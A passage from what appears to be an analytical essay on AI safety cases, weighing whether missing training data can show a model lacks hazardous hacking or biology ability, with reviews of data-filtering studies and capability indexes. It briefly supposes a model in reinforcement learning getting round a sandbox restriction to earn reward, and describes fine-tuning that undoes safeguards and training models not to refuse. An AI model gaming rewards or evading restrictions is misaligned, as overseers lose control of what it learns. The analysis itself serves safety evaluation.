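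Anthropic has since stopped relying on inability for this domain. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, both are configurations of one model, and the generally available Fable has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain hacking and biology tasks. In the safety case literature, this is an argument from control.

### Where the skill came from

Several facts fit Anthropic's account. The *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes large improvements in software engineering, reasoning, computer use and research assistance as well as hacking, and Anthropic's index of general capability rose faster than its earlier trend. Anthropic saw early signs of strong general ability during training and was worried enough to hold a 24-hour safety review before wide internal use. Better tools don't explain the result, since Carlini and colleagues searched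 for flaws with the same simple software setup they had used for earlier models. Their main instruction amounted to asking the model to find a vulnerability.

A rival explanation is that Anthropic trained the model heavily on security tasks. Hacking suits reinforcement learning unusually well, because the web has a vast supply of software to practise on and a program can check whether an attack worked far more easily than anyone can invent one. Anthropic had already built environments for training models to code, and it could have turned its security tests into training exercises. The pattern of scores also suggests targeted training. The gains were very large in hacking, substantial in programming and smaller in most other areas, and a spike in one skill often means that the developer trained for it.

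The evidence for heavy security training is circumstantial. It shows that such training would have been easy and effective, but not that it happened. The spike in hacking ability is also weaker evidence because a long attack succeeds only if many steps do, so general gains in reliability can produce a spike too.

Epoch AI's review suggests that the spike was in exploit development. The group combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of them tests of that skill, into a single index. It found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a wide 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Anthropic's researchers also saw the greatest change there. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) call it a step-change and say that the model's ability to combine flaws into complete attacks worried them most.

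The evidence on finding vulnerabilities is much less clear. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on public record was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million of free use, so part of the rise may be due to people looking harder. In curl, which is heavily audited and which other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the new model's advantage in this area is more that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws matter.

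General improvement could produce this split without targeted training. If earlier models could already find nearly all the flaws, further gains would show up mainly in exploitation, where there was more room to improve and the work has more steps.

Biology fits Anthropic's account less well. The system card describes Mythos Preview as more capable than earlier models in biology and chemistry, but "effectively similar" for the overall risk assessment. So if general gains produced the hacking skill, they did not produce a comparable change in the other main hazardous domain. This may be because hacking is closer to programming, where the model improved most. Training on security tasks would also explain the difference.

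The public evidence doesn't settle the matter. Anthropic knows what it trained the model on, so its direct statement deserves more weight than an outsider's inference from scores, but the wording of that statement leaves much unspecified.

### What each explanation does to the argument

If the skill emerged from general gains, line 3 of the data-absence argument is false in an important case. A company could have truthfully reported that it had not set out to teach hacking, assumed from the old result that its models still almost never develop exploits, and underestimated the Firefox count by a factor of about ninety.

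Even then, Mythos Preview is an imperfect test of the premise, which concerns post-training, because it was a new model with its own pretraining. Some of its gain may come from having learned more from the security material on the web. The case is therefore better evidence that hazardous ability can follow general capability than that a given round of post-training on mathematics and code would raise that ability. The change between the two versions of the model is closer to a company updating an existing system, but Anthropic has not described what it changed.

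If Anthropic did train the model on security tasks, this case doesn't refute line 3. Instead, line 2, the claim that the post-training data contained nothing about the domain, would be false, and a reviewer who relied on Anthropic's public description would have accepted it. Anthropic could still reason correctly, since it would know what it had done. But a safety case has to persuade someone other than its author, and that person would have to take the most important fact on trust.

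### Why outsiders cannot check the data

Anthropic's short description of the training data lists public information from the web, public and private data sets, and data generated by other models. It says the model then went through "substantial post-training and fine-tuning" to turn it into an assistant with the intended values. The description gives the types of source but not the subjects they cover, so readers can't tell from it whether the model practised on thousands of hacking exercises or none.

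The statement about hacking is more specific, but it is about what the company intended. A company could train a model to repair insecure code, for example, which would teach it a great deal about insecure code, without explicitly training it to attack anything. Carlini and colleagues themselves say that the same improvements made the model better at both patching vulnerabilities and exploiting them. Line 2 needs a claim about what the data contained, whatever the company's purpose. Readers easily confuse the two claims. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article on the education site DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic "didn’t train Claude Mythos Preview on security-related tasks", which is considerably stronger than what Anthropic wrote.

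An auditor with full access to the data would do better, but would still have to decide which data belongs to the domain. Many security flaws are ordinary programming mistakes that happen to be dangerous, so a collection of routine bug fixes contains security lessons even if nobody labels them that way. If the auditor counts all those fixes as security data, almost no coding model satisfies line 2. Counting only exercises labelled as hacking makes line 2 easy to satisfy, but satisfying it is then weak evidence of what the model learned.

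Reinforcement learning adds a further difficulty, because the model learns from its own attempts, while an inventory lists only the problems the developer set. A model working on a programming task in a restricted environment might discover that getting round a restriction earns the reward, and so practise a security skill on a task that nobody would classify as security. To catch this, the auditor would have to search the records of the training runs as well as the task list.

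The clearest way to find out where the skill came from would be to train the model again without anything related to security and compare the two, but this would be extremely expensive for a frontier model. Anthropic could more cheaply sort its reinforcement learning tasks by subject, have an outside auditor check the sorting, and publish how much of the training went to each subject. This would not solve the boundary problem, but it would show whether the model's training included a few incidental security problems or a whole programme of them.

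The AI Security Institute could measure the jump without settling whether Anthropic had trained the model for the skill or produced it unintentionally, because the result is the same either way.

### Proteins from a general-purpose model

The same gap in disclosure limits what anyone can conclude from a result in biology. On November 24, 2026, OpenAI published *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, which reports that the company's general-purpose GPT-6 models can design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. A protein is a chain of chemical units called amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. To design one, a scientist needs a shape that will do the job and a sequence of amino acids that will fold into it. Scientists have lately relied on specialised AI models for both.

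In the main laboratory experiment, GPT-6.2 received the structures of five target proteins, each marked to show where a small new protein should attach. The model wrote code that generated the shapes of the new proteins. A specialised model, SolubleMPNN, then proposed their sequences, and other specialised models helped to choose which candidates to make. OpenAI's laboratory partner, Onava, tested 322 candidates, and 35 (10.9%) attached to their targets. Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) reports that 18 of the 35 successes were for one target and that another target had only one. The experiment therefore supports a claim about the shapes GPT-6.2 generated, but the rest of the result is partly due to the specialised models.

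In a second experiment, OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 the shapes of small binding proteins with the original sequences hidden, and asked for new sequences. Results ranged from 75 successes in 88 designs for one target to 8 in 59 for another. For three unpublished shapes, 14 of 107 designs attached. OpenAI offers these as evidence that the model was doing more than recalling examples. The evidence is good on that narrow point, because the model can't have memorised answers to problems that were never published.

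Carlini and colleagues do the same by testing Mythos Preview on flaws that nobody had yet discovered. Both tests rule out memory of the particular answer. Neither shows whether the developer trained the model on thousands of similar problems, which is what matters for the data-absence argument, because a model with that training would be expected to handle new ones.

OpenAI has not disclosed what biological data went into GPT-6. HeadTopics' *GPT-6シリーズが生物学に特化したAIなしでタンパク質を設計できることが判明、実験室での検証にも成功*, a Japanese account that draws on coverage in the journal *Nature*, relays the complaint that this makes it hard to separate recall from real generalisation. Some scientists suspect that part of the result reproduces the training data, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets*. OpenAI trained an earlier model, GPT-4b micro, on proteins, as described in its *Accelerating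 life sciences research with Retro Biosciences*, and it also sells a separate life sciences model, GPT-Rosalind, but neither fact shows what GPT-6 was trained on.

"General-purpose" describes the range of uses a model is meant for. It doesn't mean that the developer left biology out of the training data. The protein result therefore can't count as a case of transfer, and it doesn't weaken line 3. But it does show that a reviewer who assumed from the label that the model couldn't design proteins would have been wrong.

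A result from Anthropic three months earlier shows that the origin of a skill may matter little in practice. Claude produced working binders for 14 of 15 targets, with success rates of roughly 22% to 35%. These rates aren't comparable with OpenAI's 10.9% because the targets and the filtering differed. *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point* (Horsman, 2026) explains that Claude ran specialised design programs that anyone can download, following a prompt of about 30,000 tokens (word fragments) on how to conduct such a project. Most of the biological skill was in the tools and the instructions.

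General improvement has not made models equally good at every biology task. OpenAI also asked its models to predict the complete structure of a protein from its sequence. HeadTopics reports how closely the predictions matched the real structure on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.6 scored 0.16, GPT-6.2 scored 0.26 and an unreleased research model scored 0.38. ESMFold2, a model built for this task, scored 0.93.

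## When missing data does keep a model ignorant

The pretraining data for the models described so far almost certainly covered biology and computer security, so leaving those subjects out of post-training could not make the models ignorant of them. A developer who removes a subject from the data before pretraining has a much better argument that the model is ignorant of it.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough experiment of this kind in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on all the data. For the others, they first removed documents related to dual-use biology, meaning biology useful for both medicine and weapons.

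### How the filter worked

The filter first checks each pretraining document against a list of warning terms, which a language model drew up from 24,453 documents on the unwanted topics. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained too few of these terms to need further checks. A small classifier model then checks the rest to separate hazardous documents from ordinary biology. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training.

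O'Brien and colleagues built two versions of the filter. The strong filter skips the classifier and discards every document the word list catches. It removed 8.42% of documents from the main training run and 9.36% from a final stage of 50 billion tokens, which concentrates on instructive and specialised text. The weak filter treats the main run the same way but uses the classifier in the final stage, where it removed 4.96%. The researchers chose to discard too much rather than too little, so both filters also removed a good deal of harmless science.

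The researchers measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. Someone who knows no biology can score 46% on it by always picking the longest answer, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that three other language models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a set of 1,076 questions in which the model was never shown the options together. For these, they compared the probability the model gave each answer on its own. On this second set, the filtered models scored at about chance. On general tests, they scored about the same as the unfiltered model.

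### What further training changed

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens about the hazardous topics. The filtered models resisted this better than models with any of the other safeguards tested. Safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. The result matters for the inability argument because that argument requires a model to keep failing its proxy tasks even after fine-tuning aimed at them. O'Brien and colleagues don't claim that the protection is permanent, and they point out that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands.

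The researchers also repeated the fine-tuning with WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, which was their closest test to an ordinary update. The filtered models' scores on hazardous biology did not change. The same text quickly undid "circuit breaking", a post-training method that scrambles a model's processing of a chosen topic, in models that had learned the biology. The unrelated text could bring the biology back in these models because, unlike the filtered ones, they had it stored.

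This result supports the data-absence argument. But WikiText is a poor stand-in for the updates that matter most, because learning to predict encyclopedia articles is unlikely to make a model much better at reasoning. The study included no reinforcement learning on mathematics or code, so although it shows that unrelated text doesn't supply missing facts, it doesn't show what happens when a filtered model becomes a much better reasoner.

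Another of the study's experiments suggests that such a model could still be dangerous. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and gave the model the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models then answered well, as did the unfiltered one. They could use facts they hadn't learned once someone supplied them, and a search tool can supply them too. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with the same search tool may not need the model. That is reasonable for a task that needs one fact from one abstract, but less so for a task that requires combining dozens of papers.

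The models were also small and had no training in following instructions or reasoning. The researchers stopped training once the models could score above 50% on the original test, which measures recall. Nobody asked the models to plan an experiment or work out why one had failed.

### Does filtering still work in larger models?

Two studies from 2026 suggest that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. Both express a model's ignorance as an amount of computing:

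compute ratio = computing an unfiltered model needs to predict text in the domain equally well ÷ computing used for the full training run

A ratio of 1 means the filter had no effect. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medicine from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. For the largest model, the ratio was about 1/30 when they removed whole documents and about 1/7,000 when they removed individual tokens. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) withheld virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, and found that the gap widened as models grew, up to 5 billion parameters. They suggest that small models mostly learn general features of language, which any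 text can teach, while larger ones get more of their improvement from domain-specific material.

These results depend on finding nearly all of the unwanted material. When Roland and colleagues left half of their training data unlabelled, the filtered models were about as good on the withheld subjects as an unfiltered model 85% of the way through training. Rathi and Radford found that small increases in labelling errors made filtering noticeably less effective. They warn that much larger models might learn a dangerous ability from the few examples the filter misses.

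In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic report that their best filter cut a model's score on weapons-related questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, where chance is 25%. The classifier that best recognised harmful documents in tests did badly when they added it to the filter, and the resulting model scored slightly higher on those questions than one trained without filtering. They had tested the classifier on documents written by a language model, and real web pages may have been too different.

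The largest filtered model with a published comparison is OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI filtered its pretraining data for hazardous biology and roughly halved several biology data sets. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, compared it with o4-mini, which had about the same general scores but had not had its biology data halved. They trained both models not to refuse and found that gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general scores would predict. For this pair, general scores predicted biology performance better than the contents of the training data did. However, the comparison mostly tests the halving, and half of a very large amount of biology data may be enough to learn the subject, so the result doesn't contradict the smaller studies, which removed nearly all the relevant data.

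### Biological models trained without viruses

Specialised biological models allow a cleaner test, because their training data consists of labelled genetic or protein sequences. For *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues trained models with up to 3 billion parameters on non-viral proteins. The models were worse at predicting viral proteins but almost as good at predicting others, and the effect was greater in larger models. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance for less than $80 of computing.

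Two of their other results matter more for ordinary updates. One is about predicting how mutations change a protein. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, those trained without viral proteins still improved 36% as much on viral proteins as the unfiltered models did. The uncertainty is large (13% to 60%), and the filtered data still contained some close relatives of viral proteins. But a substantial part of the gain seems to have come from the models getting better in general.

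The other result is a counterexample to the reassuring one from WikiText. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered model on mutation measurements from only non-viral proteins. Its score on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the original gap with the unfiltered model. On a separate set of viral measurements, the same training closed 33% of the gap. The unfiltered model also improved and stayed ahead, so the missing data still made a difference. The Wikipedia articles had little in common with the biology questions, whereas here the training and the test required the same skill on different proteins.

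A domain can also be hard to remove completely from the data. *ViroBench* (2026), a set of tests on viral genomes, finds that training on viruses generally matters more than model size. Yet one model with no viral sequences in its training data was still highly competitive, probably because the genomes of other organisms contain remnants of ancient viruses.

Something similar happened with Evo 2, a genome model whose developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) found that its internal representations still carried information about how mutations affect these viruses, and they extracted enough of it to match a model trained on unfiltered data. But that level of performance is weak. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation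 Models* puts the correlation with real measurements at only about 0.2 and calls the ability too unreliable to weaponise easily.

### Facts and skills come from different data

A fact may appear in only a few documents, so a filter can remove all of them. Skills are harder to remove because a model can learn them from many sources. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) traced the answers of two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, to the pretraining documents that had influenced those answers most. For factual questions, the models relied on mostly different documents for each question, and the answer often appeared in them. When the models solved mathematics problems of the same type, the same documents tended to influence many of the answers. These documents usually showed how to solve that type of problem, for example with a formula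 or code, but didn't contain the answer.

Filtering pretraining data can therefore prevent a model from storing certain facts, but leaving a subject out of post-training can't. A gap in pretraining may also last through a lot of later training. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) argues that adding missing skills afterwards takes something closer to continued pretraining than to a short round of post-training. So the objection is right that training data can be evidence of what a model can do, but a gap in post-training data alone doesn't show that the model lacks an ability.

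### A test for what is holding the model back

Whether filtering helps depends on whether the model fails mainly because it lacks knowledge or because it lacks the skill to use what it knows, which varies by domain. *Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) found signs of this difference in models with 7 billion parameters. In four of five medical tests, accuracy correlated more strongly with the correctness of the facts a model used than with the quality of its reasoning. In mathematics, reinforcement learning helped most, raising average accuracy from 40.5% to 61.7%.

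When a model fails a proxy task, a developer can find out which limit applies by checking whether the model can state the necessary facts when asked for them separately, and whether it succeeds at the task when the facts are in the prompt.

| Knows the facts when asked | Succeeds when given the facts | What is missing | Could training elsewhere fix it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Knowledge | Unlikely, unless someone supplies the facts |
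| Yes | No | Skill | Quite possibly |
| Yes | Yes | Use of stored knowledge | Yes, and a better prompt might be enough |
| No | No | Probably both | Only in part |

Researchers have tried both halves of this test. In *FinEval-KR* (2025), a study of financial problems, removing key knowledge from the prompt cut the accuracy of two models by about 28%. Supplying it helped but didn't guarantee a right answer. *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (2025) tested models separately on reasoning about clinical cases and on knowing the relevant facts. The models scored 25% on the reasoning and 92% on the facts. The paper attributes this gap to a basic limitation of such models, but reasoning training is also meant to fix this kind of failure.

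The answer is often a matter of degree. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) treats knowledge and reasoning as two ends of a continuum, since most tasks need both. The developer should therefore apply the test to each proxy task and repeat it as the model improves.

### Hacking and weapons biology

Hacking is limited mostly by skill. The general knowledge is public and overlaps heavily with ordinary programming, so a filter that removed it would make the model worse at programming. The specific facts are often in the program under attack, which the model can read or probe. The remaining work is finding a flaw and carrying out many steps without a mistake. Wallace and colleagues' attempt to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible reflects this difference between hacking and biology. They gave the model specialist data and a web browser for biology, and had it practise on capture-the-flag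 exercises for hacking. Roland and colleagues' result on cybersecurity is weak evidence against this view, because they measured how well models predicted the text of research papers, not whether the models could break into a system.

Weapons biology depends more on knowledge. Some of the relevant facts are specialised and appear in few documents, and some practical know-how is hardly written down. Filtering has the best chance of working here, which fits Hu and colleagues' finding that mathematics training did not help on knowledge-heavy tests. But a person attempting such a project would also need help with skills such as planning and dealing with experiments that go wrong.

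The balance also changes as models improve. In April 2026, SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models for biological risk, examined pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The models scored higher than all the human experts on its tests of biological knowledge. They also did well on tests that required carrying out a task, but those results were less conclusive. For a model like this, a lack of textbook knowledge is no longer much of a barrier.

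### What a developer would have to prove

Missing data could help support a claim that a model can't do something if the developer showed that the domain was absent from all of the model's training, including pretraining and any text generated by other models. A model trained on no virology papers could still learn virology from the answers of another model that was trained on them.

The developer would also need to show that the filter worked on the real data, by training a filtered and an unfiltered model and comparing them. A good classifier score isn't enough, as Anthropic's experience shows. The filtered model should still lack the knowledge after serious fine-tuning on the domain. The two-question test should also show that the model fails the proxy tasks because it lacks that knowledge.

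Whether a model stays ignorant also depends on what users can do with it. If they can give it documents or a search tool, or download it and train it further, they can supply what the filter removed. A developer who prevents this is relying partly on control, and should say so in the safety case.

Finally, the developer would have to show that the model stays ignorant after the kind of update in question. Roland and colleagues list the effect of post-training on their withheld subjects as an open question. Researchers could investigate it by giving a filtered model and an otherwise identical unfiltered model the same reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, then testing both on the missing domain, with and without documents. They could start with the models O'Brien and colleagues have published, though at 6.9 billion parameters these are much smaller than frontier models.

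## Measuring general capability and how well it predicts one domain

Few developers could meet all of those conditions, so most inability claims will have to rest on the model's general capability. A single benchmark is a bad way to measure it. Two models of very different capability can both score zero if the test is too hard for them, or nearly 100% if it is too easy. Many pairs of models also have no benchmark in common.

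Examiners face the same problem when students sit different exams. They use item response theory, which estimates the students' ability and the exams' difficulty together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) adapts this method to AI models, using scores from many benchmarks to estimate a model's general capability as a single number, called a capability index.

### From many scores to one number

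The index rests on one formula:

expected score = logistic(slope × (capability − difficulty)) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

The logistic function is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The other terms are:

- **Capability** belongs to the model and is the same whichever test it takes.
- **Difficulty** belongs to the benchmark and is on the same scale as capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.
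- **Slope** also belongs to the benchmark. The higher it is, the faster scores rise as models improve.

Suppose model A has taken only an easy test and scored 80%, while model B has taken only a hard test and scored 40%. To compare them, a tester has to know how much harder the second test is, and other models can supply that. Say a third model took both tests and scored 73% and 27%. If both tests have a slope of 0.1, the formula places this model 10 points above the difficulty of the easy test and 10 points below that of the hard one. The tests are therefore 20 points apart. If the easy test is at 130 and the hard one at 150, the rest follows:

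| Model | Test taken | Score | Estimated capability | Expected score on the other test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Easy (130) | 80% | 144 | 35% |
| B | Hard (150) | 40% | 146 | 83% |

Model B comes out slightly ahead, although its score was half as high.

In a real fit, a program adjusts every capability, difficulty and slope at once until the expected scores are as close as possible to the actual ones. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the scores they would have had if every model had been tested on every benchmark. They gave the program no release dates or computing budgets, so the steady rise they found in the best models' capability was not built into the method.

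Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it combines 41 benchmarks. The formula doesn't determine the scale's zero point or unit size, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It then estimates every other model's position relative to those two, with a 90% interval.

To show the effect of the slope, Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract grid puzzles. Both benchmarks have a difficulty of 145.4.

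| Benchmark | Slope | Expected score at 140 | Expected score at 150 | Points needed to go from 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeirdML | 0.08 | 39% | 59% | about 35 |
| ARC-AGI | 0.21 | 25% | 72% | about 13 |

The same ten-point rise in the index goes with a moderate gain on one test and a very large gain on the other. To know what gain to expect on a test of hazardous ability, a developer therefore needs that test's slope and difficulty as well as the index.

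### Indexes for one domain, and Anthropic's own

Epoch also calculates versions of the index for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. For mathematics and software, it keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimates each model's capability using only the scores from that domain. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the example of a model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155. Such a model does as well on mathematics tests as a typical model at 160, but less well on other tests.

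This gap between a model's domain score and its general score is close to what a safety case needs, but Epoch scales the domain versions to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. That is a serious limitation because the cyber index would not show if all models were improving much faster in hacking than in everything else. It could still show one company's models suddenly pulling ahead in hacking.

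The general index includes almost no security benchmarks, so Epoch added 34 of them to build the cyber version. Some models, including the early version of Claude Mythos Preview, have enough security scores for a cyber index but too few other scores for a general one. Readers therefore can't use the published figures to compare that model's cyber and general capability, although its hacking skill is the one that most needs explaining.

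Anthropic can make that kind of comparison privately. Its own version of the index covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few models have scores on both the internal and the public benchmarks, so the company warns that its numbers aren't comparable with Epoch's. To check whether its models were improving faster than before, it divided their recent rate of improvement on the index by the earlier rate. The ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where it placed the break between the two periods. Anthropic considers the choice of benchmarks the greatest source of uncertainty, since another reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview look more or less exceptional.

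### How closely the tests agree

A single score can stand for a model's ability in biology or hacking only if tests on different subjects rank models in much the same order. Rank correlation measures how closely two orders agree. It is 1 if two tests put the models in exactly the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of tests. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A model's rank in mathematics therefore predicts its rank in coding nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test. The index's correlations with the individual benchmarks range from 0.46 to 0.96, with a median of 0.90, but these figures are inflated because each benchmark is part of the index.

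The wide range of capability among the models also inflates the agreement. Across a whole primary school, shoe size predicts reading ability quite well because older children have bigger feet and read better, but within one class it predicts almost nothing. One of Epoch's data sets runs from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and nearly any test would put models that far apart in the same order. Another covers only models released since December 2024, whose order is more likely to vary from test to test. A safety case usually compares similar models, such as one model before and after an update, so 0.73 probably overstates the agreement in such comparisons.

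A second way to measure agreement is principal component analysis. It finds the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible, and then further sums that account for what is left. If the first sum, called the first component, accounts for nearly all the variation, one number is enough to summarize each model's scores.

Published figures for the share of variance explained by the first component vary considerably. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, it explains about half. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, found 71% for 26 chat models and 78% for 27 base models. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, applied factor analysis, a related method, to 156 models and 10 benchmarks and found that a single factor explained 75%.

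A simple formula helps to explain the differences. If every pair among k tests has the same correlation r, then:

share held by the first component = (1 + (k − 1) × r) ÷ k

Ren and colleagues used 12 tests, with an average correlation of 0.675 for chat models. The formula gives a share of 70%, almost exactly what they found. For Epoch's 17 benchmarks, with an average correlation of 0.73, it would give about 75%. A share of one half implies an average correlation a little under 0.5, so the tests in Epoch's component analysis must have correlated much less strongly than the 17 in its correlation study.

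The likely reason is that Epoch's benchmarks were more varied. Epoch limited its component analysis to benchmarks created since 2023, which include tests of operating a computer, understanding video and playing the factory-building game Factorio. Ren and colleagues' tests were mostly questions with short answers. Haznitrama and colleagues chose ten widely used benchmarks, each with scores for more than 100 models. Epoch also filled gaps in its data with estimates based on similar models, which could have raised or lowered its result. The method doesn't explain why the 2026 figure is higher, because factor analysis counts only the variation that tests have in common and would normally give a lower share than principal components on the same data.

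These percentages all depend on which tests the researchers included, and a collection of similar tests will make a single number look like a better summary of a model's capability than it is. Haznitrama and colleagues found that scores on one set of visual puzzles, in which the model completes a grid of shapes, had a correlation of only 0.09 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks. They tested just ten models, though, so the result is consistent with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7.

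Predicting a separate measurement is harder for an index than summarising the benchmarks it is built from. Ho and colleagues tested the index against "time horizons", which estimate how long a task can take a person before a given AI model becomes unlikely to complete it. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest. The index accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with 75% for GPQA, a graduate-level science test, and a median of 62% across 18 single benchmarks. This is good evidence that combining tests helps prediction. But the tasks behind the time horizons are mostly software work, so the result supports predictions about hacking more than predictions about biology.

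### Does hazardous knowledge follow?

The earliest direct evidence on this comes from Ren and colleagues, who tested whether benchmarks presented as measures of safety actually measure general capability. They gave each model a capability score based on the first component of results on the 12 ordinary benchmarks, then calculated the rank correlation between that score and results on dozens of other tests. These included WMDP, a multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

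With WMDP scores reversed so that a higher number meant a safer model, their correlations with general capability were −0.88 for biology, −0.81 for chemistry and −0.86 for cybersecurity. More capable models therefore tended to have more hazardous knowledge. All three correlations were stronger than the 0.78 for GPQA, an ordinary science test.

These results are from 2024, and the models ranged from half a billion parameters to well over a hundred billion. A range that wide tends to inflate correlations. *Safetywashing* also tested only what models knew, not whether they could use that knowledge.

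A later analysis supports part of the finding and suggests a better predictor. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, replaces the single capability with four:

- abstract puzzles
- scientific knowledge and reasoning
- long tasks that the model carries out as an agent
- older question-answering tests

The biology and chemistry sections of WMDP fall on the science axis, alongside GPQA and the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. On this analysis, a model's science scores should predict its hazardous biological knowledge better than an index that also includes grid puzzles and office work.

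The four-axis version also predicted scores left out of the fit much better than a single number did. Some of that advantage probably comes from including human test-takers, who find the grid puzzles easy and the science questions hard. Many models show the opposite pattern, and a single scale can't represent both. Only 6% of the possible scores existed, and the analysis didn't settle on one set of axes until the researchers assumed that each release in a model family tends to improve on the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently.

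Knowledge of a subject is also only part of what makes a model dangerous. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 commercial models on hazardous knowledge, resistance to misuse and the severity of the answers they gave when they complied. It found only weak to moderate correlations among the three (0.33 to 0.56). Resistance to misuse depends on safeguards, which don't count in an argument that a model is incapable, so its weak correlation with knowledge is no objection to the index. Severity is more relevant because it is closer to what a model can do for an attacker, and a knowledge test evidently doesn't capture all of it.

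### One ability, or many trained together?

Even a very high correlation doesn't explain why scores rise together. Epoch AI's article on the first component describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each takes its own work, but developers do all of that work at once because customers want models that can do many things.

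The two worlds differ in what happens when a developer changes what it trains on. In the contingent world, the index predicts biology ability only because developers have so far improved biology along with everything else. A company that built thousands of new biology exercises could raise its model's biology ability well above the predicted level while barely raising the index. If it neglected biology instead, the index would overestimate the model's biology ability, which is the less dangerous mistake. The data-absence argument is also strongest in the contingent world, because abilities there don't improve without training specific to them.

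Epoch looked for evidence in the second component, which describes how models differ after accounting for general capability. Models score high on it if they are good at operating computers and doing office tasks but relatively poor at video, visual physics and very hard mathematics. A colleague of the article's author immediately recognised this pattern as "Claude". The five models that fit it best are all Anthropic's, and the five that fit it worst are all OpenAI's, with GPT-5 at the extreme. Ho and colleagues saw something similar when they compared actual scores with the index's predictions. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests real software problems, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images and where Google's Gemini models did better than predicted.

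Anthropic has concentrated on coding agents, so this looks like a developer getting the skills it trained for and little extra in mathematics. Epoch counts it as slight evidence for the contingent world. It can't be strong evidence, because the second component is only borderline statistically significant. Epoch thinks developers' spending on specialised training environments may be stronger evidence, but that spending would also make sense if the training carried over well to other tasks.

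Experiments that change the training data are more informative than correlations. They suggest that scores in different domains rise together partly because the domains share underlying abilities and partly because developers choose to train on all of them. In Yang and colleagues' study, logic training helped with mathematics almost as much as mathematics training did, as one would expect if the two share an underlying ability. But mathematics training did little for logic, which suggests that the correlation also depends on the choice of training data. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models are the clearest exception to the general pattern, because they lacked hazardous biology knowledge but scored about as well as the unfiltered model on general tests. A developer can therefore break the correlation on purpose, at least in pretraining.

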